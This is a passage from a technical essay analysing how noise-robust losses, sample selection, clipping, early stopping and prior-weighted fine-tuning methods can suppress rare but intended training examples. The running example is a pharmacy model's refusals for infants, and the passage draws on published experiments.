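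The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers of language models use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows that plain gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words slowly and that Adam is less affected. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, learns rare associations better than Adam. A different optimiser could therefore reduce the delay in learning a rare example. But Adam rescales parameters and not examples, so it probably helps less where a refusal shares its parameters with thousands of ordinary dialogues.

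### When the model cannot tell the exception apart

An isolated refusal meets no opposition. In the pharmacy data, similar questions with doses as answers push the other way. Suppose the model does not yet distinguish children under two from slightly older ones, and 5% of the questions in this combined group have a refusal as the target. The model can only learn one probability of refusing, p, for the whole group. If f is the share of refusals, the average loss is:

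f (1 − p^a)/a + (1 − f) (1 − (1 − p)^a)/a

At the minimum, the slope is zero, so f p^(a−1) = (1 − f)(1 − p)^(a−1). Rearranging gives:

p / (1 − p) = (f / (1 − f))^(1/(1−a))

The model's odds of refusing are the odds in the data raised to the power 1/(1 − a). *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) states that, for any number of answers, the best probability for each answer is proportional to its frequency in the data raised to that power. Only the log loss, with a power of 1, reproduces those frequencies.

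If 5% of the examples are refusals, the odds of a refusal are 1 to 19. The log loss preserves these odds, so p settles at 5%. At a = 0.7, the odds are raised to the power 3.33 and become about 1 to 18,000, so p settles at roughly 0.005%. At a = 1 the formula no longer applies, and the average loss is f + (1 − 2f)p. This is a straight line in p, and it is lowest at p = 0 whenever refusals are the minority.

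| Share of refusals in the group | Log loss | a = 0.7 | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | one in a billion | 0 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 100% |

Robust losses exaggerate whichever answer is more common. This helps against scattered errors, and it would even help the rule if the model had already isolated a group of examples in which most targets are refusals.

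The model doesn't follow the rule under the log loss either. It refuses one time in twenty, or never if the developer always takes the most likely reply. But the refusals still affect training. At p = 5% each has a weight of 0.95, and the ordinary dialogues in the group push back with the same total force. At a = 0.7, where p has fallen to 0.005%, each refusal has a weight of about 0.001. If the network begins to form a feature that separates children under two, the refusals push on that feature about 900 times more strongly under the log loss than at a = 0.7. Under the linear loss, their push fades towards zero as p does. A noise-tolerant loss can therefore keep the network from learning the distinction that would let it predict the refusals.

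### Dropping the highest losses

Loss truncation replaces these gradual weights with a choice between one and zero. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, developed it for programs that write news headlines. They checked 300 headlines from a standard dataset by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. A model trained on these headlines learns to invent facts. The average loss of such headlines was 34.3, against 20.5 for the others, so Kang and Hashimoto used a high loss as a sign of a bad headline. Their method has three steps:

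1. Train on all the data with the ordinary log loss for a while, because early losses say little about which examples are wrong.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the threshold that a chosen share c of them exceeds. Recalculate it every 10,000 examples.
3. In each batch, set the loss of every example above the threshold to zero and update the model on the rest.

Kang and Hashimoto set c at 60% for headlines. If the hand count holds for the whole dataset, at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines contained no invented facts. Human raters still judged the model's headlines more factual than those of normally trained models when the model also discarded its less likely drafts. Kang and Hashimoto explain that truncation biases the model towards "only the easily predicted (and likely factually accurate) titles". That may be a good trade-off for headlines, since a model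 can do without the unpredictable ones.

Suppose the developer in the pharmacy example sets c at 2%. The first step ends while the model still gives both the refusals and the errors a probability of 0.02, and nearly all correct doses have lower losses. The threshold then removes 200 dialogues, like the 2% filter described earlier: all the errors and refusals, and the 80 correct doses with the highest losses.

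The program computes all the losses again on the next pass, so a dropped example could return. Some of the 80 correct doses probably will, because the model keeps learning from similar dialogues, which lowers the losses on those doses. But no remaining dialogue contains a refusal, and the questions about slightly older children are all answered with doses, so the model may well become more likely to give a dose for a child of 14 months. If the refusal's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01, its loss rises from 3.9 to 4.6, and the program drops it again.

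A longer first step can prevent this. If the model had raised the probability of the refusals to 0.6 by the end of that step, their loss would be about 0.5, and the program would keep them as long as 200 other dialogues had higher losses. Since a reply's loss adds up over its tokens, a short, standard refusal may also have a lower loss than a long, unusual dosing instruction. But the program always drops 2% of the dialogues, even from a dataset with no errors.

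### Two networks that select for each other

Co-teaching (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), a well-known form of small-loss selection, trains two networks at once, starting from different random parameters. Each network picks the lowest-loss examples in the batch for the other network, which trains only on those examples.

In pass T, each network keeps a share 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1) of each batch, where τ is the estimated share of wrong labels. With τ = 2%, the networks drop 1% of each batch in the fifth pass and 2% from the tenth pass on. Han and colleagues keep more at the start, before the networks begin to memorise the errors.

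Because each network ranks losses within a batch, a refusal has a small chance of being kept. A batch of 100 dialogues contains one error on average, and each network drops the two dialogues with the highest losses. If refusals and errors have the highest losses, in random order, a network keeps a refusal only when at least two errors in the same batch rank above it. This happens about one time in ten, so a network would train on about two of the 20 refusals in each pass.

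The second network is meant to correct selection mistakes. Han and colleagues explain that when a single network selects its own training examples, a wrong selection makes it worse at selecting, so mistakes accumulate. Two different networks make partly different mistakes and can filter out each other's. But both networks learn from the same 9,880 ordinary dialogues, so both will have a high loss on the refusals. If a developer starts both from the same pretrained language model, the networks probably share even more mistakes.

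*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes small-loss selection more generally. The selected examples are the ones the model already predicts well, so their gradients are small and learning slows down. They may also lack the variety the model needs to handle new cases.

### What gradient clipping does

Gradient clipping is a common precaution against unstable training. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, the program shortens it to the limit and keeps its direction. This prevents any single update from being very large, but *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that it does not in general protect against wrong labels.

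For a linear model that learns from one example at a time, clipping has nearly the same effect as Huber's limit. If we cap the weight at 0.5, the refusal with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.99. Its probability reaches 0.5 in 9.2 time units instead of 5.6, so clipping slows the learning of the rule but doesn't prevent it. But mislabeled examples also keep influencing the model, however low a probability it assigns them. Menon and colleagues prove that for some datasets that a straight line separates perfectly when the labels are clean, the best linear classifier under such a clipped loss does no better than guessing once some labels are flipped at random.

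They then propose a different cap that does protect against wrong labels. It limits the slope of the log loss with respect to the probability, normally 1/p, to a value τ. With τ = 10, the weight below p = 0.1 becomes 10p(1 − p). On photographs in ten categories with 40% wrong labels, accuracy was 61.4% with the plain log loss, 56.7% with ordinary clipping and 83.6% with the new cap. With τ = 10, the refusal has a weight of 0.099 and needs 12.6 time units. The weight falls further as the probability falls, so the cap that resists wrong labels also gives less weight to a surprising rule.

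Most training programs clip the combined gradient of a whole batch. This scales down every example's contribution by the same factor, so a refusal keeps its share relative to the others. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient separately, which limits how much any one example can contribute.

### Why stopping early favours the common pattern

Early stopping requires no special loss. The developer ends training before the model has memorised its data, usually when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. Like small-loss selection, it relies on models learning shared patterns before individual examples, an order that *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found in experiments. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves, under assumptions about the data, that the first few updates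 of a large network fit the correct labels and barely fit the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that the same sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier, and show why. At the start, the model is about equally wrong on every example, so all examples have similar weights and the gradient points in the direction that suits the majority. As the model learns the correctly labelled examples, their weights shrink. The mislabelled examples then dominate the gradient, and the model eventually memorises all of them.

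In the pharmacy data under the log loss, the 20 refusals make up 0.2% of the total weight when all dialogues are weighted equally. Suppose that later in training the ordinary dialogues have a probability of 0.99, while the refusals and errors are still at 0.02. The ordinary dialogues now have a combined weight of 98.8, the errors 98 and the refusals 19.6, so the refusals' share has risen to 9%. A developer who stops training earlier does so before the refusals have gained this much influence.

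The proofs concern wrong labels scattered at random, but the refusals all push the model in a similar direction, so it will probably learn them after the main pattern but before most of the individual errors. There may be a good time to stop training, when the model has learned the rule but not yet the errors. Overall accuracy won't show when that is, because a held-out set of 1,000 dialogues contains only about two refusals.

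Liu and colleagues' method is meant to preserve the early stage without ending training. It keeps a running record of the model's predictions for each example and adds a term to the loss that favours agreement with them. For a wrongly labelled image, this cancels the push towards the wrong label. If the model's early prediction for a child of 14 months is a dose, the same term would work against learning the refusal.

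### Giving hard examples more weight

Some methods do the reverse and give more weight to examples that the model gets wrong. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) is about detecting objects in images, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. The focal loss multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.99 keeps one ten-thousandth of its loss, and one with p = 0.01 keeps 98%.

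Boosting combines many simple classifiers, adding each new one to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. AdaBoost, the best-known version, uses an exponential loss, which Sypherd and colleagues place in the same family as the log and linear losses. In the formula used here, the exponential loss corresponds to a = −1 and a weight of (1 − p)/p, so a refusal with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 99. In the mixed group with 5% refusals, the model would settle on refusing 19% of the time.

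The table shows how the total weight divides in the later stage of training described above, where ordinary dialogues have a weight of 0.99 and refusals and errors have a weight of 0.02.

| Loss | Ordinary dialogues | Refusals | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loss (a = 1) | 97.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| a = 0.7 | 92.8% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Log loss | 45.7% | 9.1% | 45.3% |
| Focal loss (γ = 2) | 0.02% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
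| Exponential loss (a = −1) | 1.7% | 16.4% | 81.9% |

In every row, the errors have five times the weight of the refusals. The weights depend only on the probability of the target, which is the same for both, so no loss in this table can favour the refusals over the errors. The refusals' only advantage is still their common direction. Sypherd and colleagues suggest moving the setting one way for rare classes and the other way for wrong labels, but the pharmacy data has both problems.

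Boosting gives the extra weight to the examples the model gets wrong. According to *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), AdaBoost's sensitivity to randomly flipped labels is well documented. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a theorem by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that explains why a milder loss of the same type isn't enough. The theorem covers the usual convex losses, including the exponential and logistic ones, whose slope never becomes gentler as an example gets more wrong. For each such loss and any rate of random label flips below one half, there is a learning problem on which minimising the loss fails to give useful accuracy. In the 2014 paper's tests, an alternative called BrownBoost copes with random flips. Its penalty levels off for examples that remain badly wrong, which again takes weight away from the hardest examples.

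## Experiments on classifiers trained with wrong labels

In these calculations, a refusal and an error with the same loss get the same weight. Experiments on image classifiers show how many correct examples this weighting loses in practice. Researchers take images with reliable labels, change some of the labels on purpose, and train a network on them. Because they know which labels they changed, they can count how many correct ones a method discards. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively.

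### What the methods gain under heavy noise

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, replaced half of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A network trained on these labels with the ordinary log loss ended with 55.2% accuracy on clean test images. Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, ended with 85.1%. Their new method reached 93.3%.

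Stopping the ordinary network's training early would have achieved part of this gain. At its best point, judged on separate validation images, its accuracy was about 85%, almost the same as Co-teaching's, but it then fell as the network memorised wrong labels. With 70% random labels, the ordinary network's best result (78.1%) was well above Co-teaching's (65.8%). The new method was more accurate than either at both noise levels.

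The method owes much of its lead to how it uses the images it rejects. It removes their labels but keeps the pictures, and the network guesses new labels for them. This works for a photograph of a cat because the network has seen many other cats, but it would not work for a pharmacy refusal. Without the target reply, nothing in a question about a 14-month-old child indicates the rule, so the model would probably guess a dose.

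### When a low loss does mean a correct label

Gui and colleagues also prove a condition under which small-loss selection is justified, assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. A low loss then indicates a correct label if, for every class, correct labelling is more likely than mislabelling that class as any other, or any other as that class. For example, annotators must label dogs "dog" at a higher rate than they label dogs "cat", and at a higher rate than they label cats "dog".

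With enough data, a network that minimises the log loss learns to predict how often annotators give each label to each class. If they label 70% of dogs correctly and call 20% of cats dogs, the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, for a dog labelled "dog" and −log 0.2, or 1.6, for a cat labelled "dog".

When Gui and colleagues moved 50% or 60% of each class to one particular wrong class, some wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones. In a later experiment, reported in *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026), Li, Ling and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that had already learned to match pictures with text, on a version of CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size. At a noise setting of 60%, ordinary fine-tuning gave 94.4% accuracy when the errors were spread over all classes, but 19.6% when all errors from a class went to a single wrong class. Accuracy was lower in the second case because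 wrong labels outnumbered correct ones in the affected classes.

Even where the condition holds, losses can only be compared between examples with the same label. Suppose annotators call 40% of cats dogs, and label lynxes correctly only 35% of the time, with their errors scattered over many classes. A correctly labelled lynx has a loss of 1.05, and a cat with the label "dog" has a loss of 0.92. A filter that ranks all images together by loss would discard the lynx first. Gui and colleagues therefore rank the images in each labelled class separately. With 40% confusion between similar classes such as cats and dogs, this raised the share of correct labels among the selected images from 92.0% to 95.0%.

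Ranking each type of reply separately could protect the pharmacy's refusals. A filter that drops 2% of all dialogues might remove all 20 refusals, but one that drops 2% of the doses and 2% of the refusals would remove at most one refusal. The developer would first have to sort the replies into types, a step that photographs with class labels don't need. The filter would also keep any refusals written by mistake.

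The proof also requires each of the network's predicted probabilities to differ from the ideal one by less than half the difference between the two labelling rates. If annotators correctly write a refusal for 90% of questions about small children, and wrongly write one for 1% of other questions, every error must be below 0.445. A model that gives the refusals a probability of 0.02, where the ideal network would give 0.9, is off by 0.88. The theorem therefore does not apply at the stage when a filter is most likely to remove the refusals. In the experiments, networks trained on less of the data were also worse at separating correct labels from wrong ones.

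### Counting the discarded examples

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, measured how many correct labels four selection methods miss. They averaged the results over four versions of CIFAR-100: one with 20% random errors, one with 50% random errors, one with 40% confusions within groups of classes, and one with about 40% real mistakes by paid annotators. They then added their own technique, confidence tracking, to each method.

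| What the method looks at | Correct labels discarded | With confidence tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, split into a low and a high group (GMM) | 30.7% | 17.6% |
| The network's internal features (FINE) | 14.0% | 6.9% |
| Average lead of the given label over the next best (AUM) | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| Confidence compared with the same image's history (DIST) | 15.2% | 9.7% |

Splitting by loss, the method closest to the pharmacy's filter, thus discards almost a third of the correct labels. Pan and colleagues traced this to photographs labelled "dog" on which the network's loss stayed high. When the photograph did show a dog, the probability of "dog" was low but rose faster than that of any other class, whereas when it showed a cat, the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

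Confidence tracking uses this difference. After each pass through the data, the program records how far the given label's probability is above or below that of every other class. A statistical trend test then compares each later value with each earlier one. If the given label's probability is rising relative to that of every other class, the program keeps the image, however high its loss. Adding confidence tracking to the method that splits by loss raised average accuracy over both photograph collections from 76.9% to 78.5%, compared with 66.5% for ordinary training.

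In the pharmacy, the outcome would depend on what the model learns first. If it starts by learning to give a dose for every question of this kind, the refusals at first become less probable relative to doses, and the test may reject them. The networks had 30 passes of ordinary training before any selection, which left time for a later rise to show, but developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes. Even a gap that grows at every measurement needs about five or six measurements to pass the test at the strictness Pan and colleagues chose, so the program would have to record the probabilities more often than once per pass.

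### Rare classes that never get selected

A network can learn the label of a hard image in a large class from the image's many easier neighbours, but images in a small class have few such neighbours. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied small classes using a collection of handwritten digits and one of clothing pictures. They cut five of the ten classes in each collection to 1% of their size, so that together these classes made up about 1% of the images, and then added between 10% and 40% wrong labels.

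Rare classes made up about 1% of the training labels before five standard methods selected which examples to train on, and between 0.00% and 0.17% afterward. The methods must therefore have discarded more than four fifths of the rare-class examples. About half of the test images belonged to these classes, and Xia and colleagues call the effect on accuracy "catastrophic".

Xia and colleagues give discarded examples another chance. Their program averages each example's recent losses, giving extreme values less weight, and subtracts a bonus that is larger for examples it has selected less often. If the loss then falls, the example stays in. Wrongly labeled examples receive the bonus too, so Xia and colleagues keep it small. The share of rare labels among the selected examples rose to between 0.28% and 0.60%. Accuracy was nearly 30 percentage points higher than with the other methods on the digits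 with 10% noise, and about 5 points higher on the clothing pictures.

The advantage seems to depend on the classes being unequal in size. When Pan and colleagues tested the method on the ordinary CIFAR datasets, where all classes are the same size, it averaged 75.8% and Co-teaching averaged 76.0%.

Reconsidering excluded examples could bring back more of the pharmacy refusals than of the errors, because training on a few refusals also lowers the loss on the rest, and the program may select those next.

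### Discounting hard examples on purpose

Pellegrino and colleagues take the opposite approach and design losses that ignore hard examples. Besides the loss with a cutoff, they test Blurry Loss, which multiplies the log loss by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. Below p = e^(−1/γ), the slope of the loss changes sign, so training lowers the probability further. With γ = 0.3, the best setting they found for CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, this threshold is 3.6%. At that setting, training on an example of a refusal that the model gives a probability of 2% would make the refusal less likely.

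They use these losses to find label errors and score the results by F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the errors and flags few correct labels.

| Loss | F1 with 10% wrong labels | F1 with 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.503 | 0.712 |
| Focal loss, which emphasises hard examples | 0.520 | 0.718 |
| Blurry Loss | 0.507 | 0.800 |
| Loss with a cutoff | 0.510 | 0.801 |

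On CIFAR-100, ignoring hard examples helps a great deal when 40% of the labels are wrong but hardly at all at 10%, where the focal loss does slightly better. An F1 of about 0.5 means that the method misses about half or more of the errors, or that about half or more of its alarms are false. The pharmacy's error rate is only 1%, so the developer would have little to gain.

If a pharmacist reads the flagged dialogues before anyone deletes them, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve, because the pharmacist would recognise the refusals as correct. The danger arises when the developer deletes flagged dialogues automatically or trains the final model with the same loss. Pellegrino and colleagues did not measure accuracy on rare classes, and all their main datasets have classes of similar size.

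### Small groups under privacy limits and label noise

Two older experiments had already tested how much rare examples matter. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, published in 2019 by Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov, compared ordinary training with differentially private training. Private training lowered accuracy for everyone, but most for groups with few examples. When networks classified faces by gender, for instance, accuracy fell more for people with darker skin, who were a small part of the training data.

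In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested Feldman's theory of memorisation in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image datasets to find which training examples the networks had memorised. Removing these examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Many of the memorised examples that improved accuracy each closely resembled a particular test image.

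Both experiments mainly concern correctly labelled data. More recent studies combine small classes with wrong labels and find that noise-tolerant methods can do worse than no protection. In *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators tend to mistake rare things for common ones, such as a rare lung disease for pneumonia. They made the largest class in CIFAR-10 ten times the size of the smallest, then relabelled some examples as members of larger classes.

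| Noise level | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 82.6% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 65.8% | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| 40% | 59.4% | 29.6% | 80.4% |

Co-teaching helps at 10% noise but does serious harm from 20% on. The wrong labels make the small classes even smaller, and co-teaching then probably removes much of what is left when it drops the examples with the highest losses. At 40% noise, the robust loss by Zhang and Sabuncu was slightly better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (63.0% against 59.4%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (30.7% against 34.6%).

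Chen and colleagues' method is designed to assign each of the network's internal features to a single class, and it suppresses the features of classes that it classifies as wrong for an image. It was the most accurate method at every noise level, but it improved accuracy most for common classes. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 62.1% for common classes and from 28.2% to 32.5% for rare ones.

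### Cleaner labels and lower accuracy

A method can correct more labels than it spoils without improving accuracy, as Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) show in *CARE*. They used CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong and the largest class ten times the size of the smallest, and fine-tuned CLIP on four versions of the labels.

| Labels | Wrong labels | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
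| Uncorrected | 50% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Earlier correction method, first setting | 24% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Earlier correction method, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| CARE | 28% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

The earlier method, which treats all classes alike, halved the number of wrong labels, but accuracy barely improved in one setting and fell by nearly three points in the other. CARE left more wrong labels in the data but gave the best accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which labels each method corrects. The training loss gives extra weight to rare classes, so errors left in those classes do more damage.

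CARE, a method designed for rare classes, combines the given label with two predictions, one from CLIP's knowledge of the class names and one from the network being trained. For rare classes, it considers only the few most confident predictions. In a separate comparison, this reduced the share of wrong labels in rare classes from 72.8% to 53.3%, still more than half. Accuracy on those classes rose from 72.3% to 77.3%, while accuracy on common classes fell from 83.4% to 81.8%.

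Much of the recent progress comes from knowledge outside the training data. In *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, Li and colleagues made the largest class in CIFAR-10 a hundred times the size of the smallest and gave half the images a wrong label, usually that of a common class. Networks without CLIP reached 38.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 22.9% with Co-teaching and 73.6% with the best specialised method. CLIP reached 87.2% without any training on these images, and fine-tuning it with their method raised this to 91.9%.

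CLIP can correct the label on a picture of a frog because it was trained on pictures of frogs. A rule that a developer has just chosen may contradict what the pretrained model has learned. Li and colleagues' program compares the labels in each batch with CLIP's predictions and, if too few agree, trains the network towards those predictions. In a similar scheme for the pharmacy, 20 refusals alone would be too few to trigger this correction. But if many ordinary labels also disagreed with the pretrained model, the correction would apply to the refusals too. If the pretrained model would give a small child a dose, the correction would then move the network away from the rule.

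### How a rule differs from a rare class

Frogs and ships look different, so a network that learns to recognise a few frogs doesn't have to unlearn anything about ships. The pharmacy refusals are exceptions that contradict very similar examples. None of these experiments includes exceptions of that kind, so they may underestimate how easily a method discards a rule.

In other respects, these experiments may overestimate the problem. Most use noise levels between 10% and 60%, and several methods remove examples in proportion to the noise level, which the researchers often supply. A developer who expects errors in 1% of dialogues would discard far fewer of them. Most of the networks also start from random parameters, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning. In the experiment with the hundredfold difference in class size, ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reached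 83.5% accuracy, more than twice that of ordinary training from scratch.

The artificial errors are also simpler than real ones. They usually depend only on the class, while real annotators make more mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures. Those pictures tend to have high losses even when labelled correctly, so wrong labels on them are harder to separate from correct ones. Pan and colleagues' test has more realistic errors because it used paid annotators, but its classes are still equal in size.

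The test sets usually contain the same number of images for each class, so failing on a rare class noticeably lowers the score. This would not happen with a test set of ordinary pharmacy questions.

### Asking a second model what is learnable

Instead of judging an example by its loss alone, a program can compare two models. *RHO-LOSS*, the method in Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, first trains a small model on held-out data, meaning examples set aside from the main training set. It then scores each training example as follows:

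score = loss under the model in training − loss under the held-out model

At each step, the program draws a large batch, scores every example and trains the main model on the 10% with the highest scores. An example that the main model has already learned has a low score because the main model's loss on it is low. A mislabeled example usually has a low score because the held-out model can't predict its label either. High scores go to examples whose labels the held-out model predicts well and the main model doesn't yet.

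On a million clothing pictures with labels from the web, RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy in 2 passes, while random selection of training examples needed 30. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, final accuracy was 91% with RHO-LOSS, 85% with random selection and 28% when selecting the examples with the highest losses.

The result for the pharmacy depends on whether the held-out model has learned the rule. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the scores follow from the formula.

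| Dialogue | Probability under the main model | Probability under the held-out model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, already learned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Dose, half learned | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Annotation error | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 |
| Refusal, held-out model knows the rule | 0.02 | 0.8 | 3.69 |
| Refusal, held-out model lacks the rule | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 |

If the held-out data lack the rule, a refusal gets the same score as an error, and both rank below dialogues that the model has already learned. The program would then almost never train on the refusals, unless the held-out model was likely to refuse from the start, as a pretrained language model might be.

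A random tenth of the pharmacy data contains two refusals on average, and there is a 12% chance that it contains none. Two may be too few for a small model to learn from. Mindermann and colleagues save computing time by using weak held-out models, one of which reached only 62% accuracy on the clothing pictures. In a variant for smaller datasets, they split the training data in half and let a model trained on each half score the other. Each model would then see about ten refusals and be more likely to learn from them.

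Their experiment with rare classes supports the same conclusion. They kept all images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of the images from the other 80. RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, because the held-out data also contained few of them. This is partly intended, since the method is designed to reduce the average loss on data like the held-out set, and rare cases contribute little to that average.

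Mindermann and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the method could favour minority groups, because models learn majority groups sooner, or neglect minority groups, because those groups affect the held-out loss less. They suggest choosing the held-out data so that every group counts. A pharmacy developer could do this by writing a few hundred more refusals for the held-out set. If the held-out model learned the rule from these examples, the 20 refusals in the training data would have some of the highest scores in their batches.

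## Fine-tuning language models with losses that trust what the model already believes

RHO-LOSS needs a second model to estimate which labels are learnable. A pretrained language model has learned from so much text that its own probabilities can partly replace that second model. Since 2025, several research groups have built fine-tuning losses on this idea. These prior-leaning losses give most weight to target tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and little to the rest.

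These losses are meant to solve two problems. First, the training data for reasoning tasks often contain worked solutions thousands of tokens long. Only the final answer has to be right, so a model that learns to reproduce every token mostly learns one author's wording. Second, fine-tuning on unlikely tokens changes the parameters a great deal, which can damage unrelated abilities.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

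Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). It multiplies the log loss of each target token by the probability p that the model currently gives that token:

loss of a token = −[p] × log p

The brackets mean that the program treats the multiplier as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so the multiplier cancels the division. DFT therefore makes the same updates as the linear loss, 1 − p, and again gives unlikely tokens very little weight. Zhang and Sabuncu studied the linear loss in 2018 as a defence against wrong image labels.

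Wu and colleagues arrived at this loss from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and is rewarded for good ones. They show that ordinary fine-tuning has the same average gradient as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. If the model produces the target reply with probability π, the reward is 1/π for exactly that reply and zero for any other. The reward is about 1.1 for a target with a probability of 0.9 and 100 for one with a probability of 0.01. Wu and colleagues blame unstable training and overfitting to rare replies on this increase in reward as π falls. Multiplying by π makes the reward 1 for every target.

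The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the large reward is a fault. If a model produces a reply once in 100 attempts, the reply needs a reward of 100 to count as one full example. With a reward of 1, it counts as a hundredth. That small weight is normal in reinforcement learning, where the model can learn only from replies it has tried, but a developer who writes a target reply is supplying one that the model might never try. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't draw replies from the model, so it avoids the random swings that such large rewards would cause. In terms of the score, a token's weight under the log loss never exceeds 1.

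DFT nevertheless works well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, averaged 15.9% on five tests before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, but DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces the model's existing beliefs. They also warn that it may not suit hard examples or subjects that are rare in the training data, because the model initially assigns these low probabilities.

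After DFT, the target tokens that still had very low probabilities were mainly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". A model can solve equations without learning where one author put the commas. But when it is supposed to refuse a customer's request for a dose, a word as ordinary as "I" can determine whether it refuses.

### When the model's existing knowledge helps

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues compared losses on eight models, 27 benchmarks and seven subject areas. They used the same family of losses as Zhang and Sabuncu, whose paper they do not cite. They expected the best loss to depend on how much the model already knew, which they estimated from the average probability it gave the target tokens before fine-tuning. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical questions, and at most 0.07 for puzzles in which the model reads a word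 drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, a task absent from pretraining.

| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23% | 22.67% | 36.51% |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55% | 33.56% | 33.83% |
| Questions in seven languages with little training text, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 16.2% | 13.3% |
| Puzzles, exact matches, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 35.20% | 0% |

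On the puzzles, fine-tuning with the linear loss made the model worse. Its answers scored 10 out of 100 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 45 before fine-tuning and 82 after fine-tuning with the log loss.

In mathematics, most of the benefit seems to come from discarding unlikely tokens. When Li and colleagues kept the log loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, the average rose to 38.16%, slightly higher than with the linear loss. They conclude that these tokens are mainly noise for a strong model. The cutoff works like the one Pellegrino and colleagues used to find mislabelled images.

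In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. With correct labels, the model reached 95.0% accuracy using the log loss and 93.4% using the linear loss. After they changed some of the labels, accuracy with the log loss fell to 27.0%, about as good as guessing, while the linear loss still gave 91.6%. The fall with the log loss is surprisingly steep for what they describe as small perturbations, and they do not report what share of the labels they changed. But the pattern is familiar from image classifiers, where a robust loss slightly lowers accuracy on clean data and greatly improves it on noisy data.

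The theoretical argument also depends on wrong targets. It compares how quickly each loss starts to improve the model, under strong simplifying assumptions. For a strong model, the proof shows that the linear loss gives faster initial improvement only if the share of wrong targets exceeds a threshold. By the same formula, the log loss gives faster initial improvement if every target is correct.

The linear loss's advantage in mathematics grew with model size, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. On general instructions, after correcting for length, an automatic judge preferred the linear-loss version 41% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model and 57.5% of the time for a 14-billion-parameter model. Developers of larger models may therefore have more reason to adopt these losses, even for datasets that contain a few rules.

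### Confident conflicts

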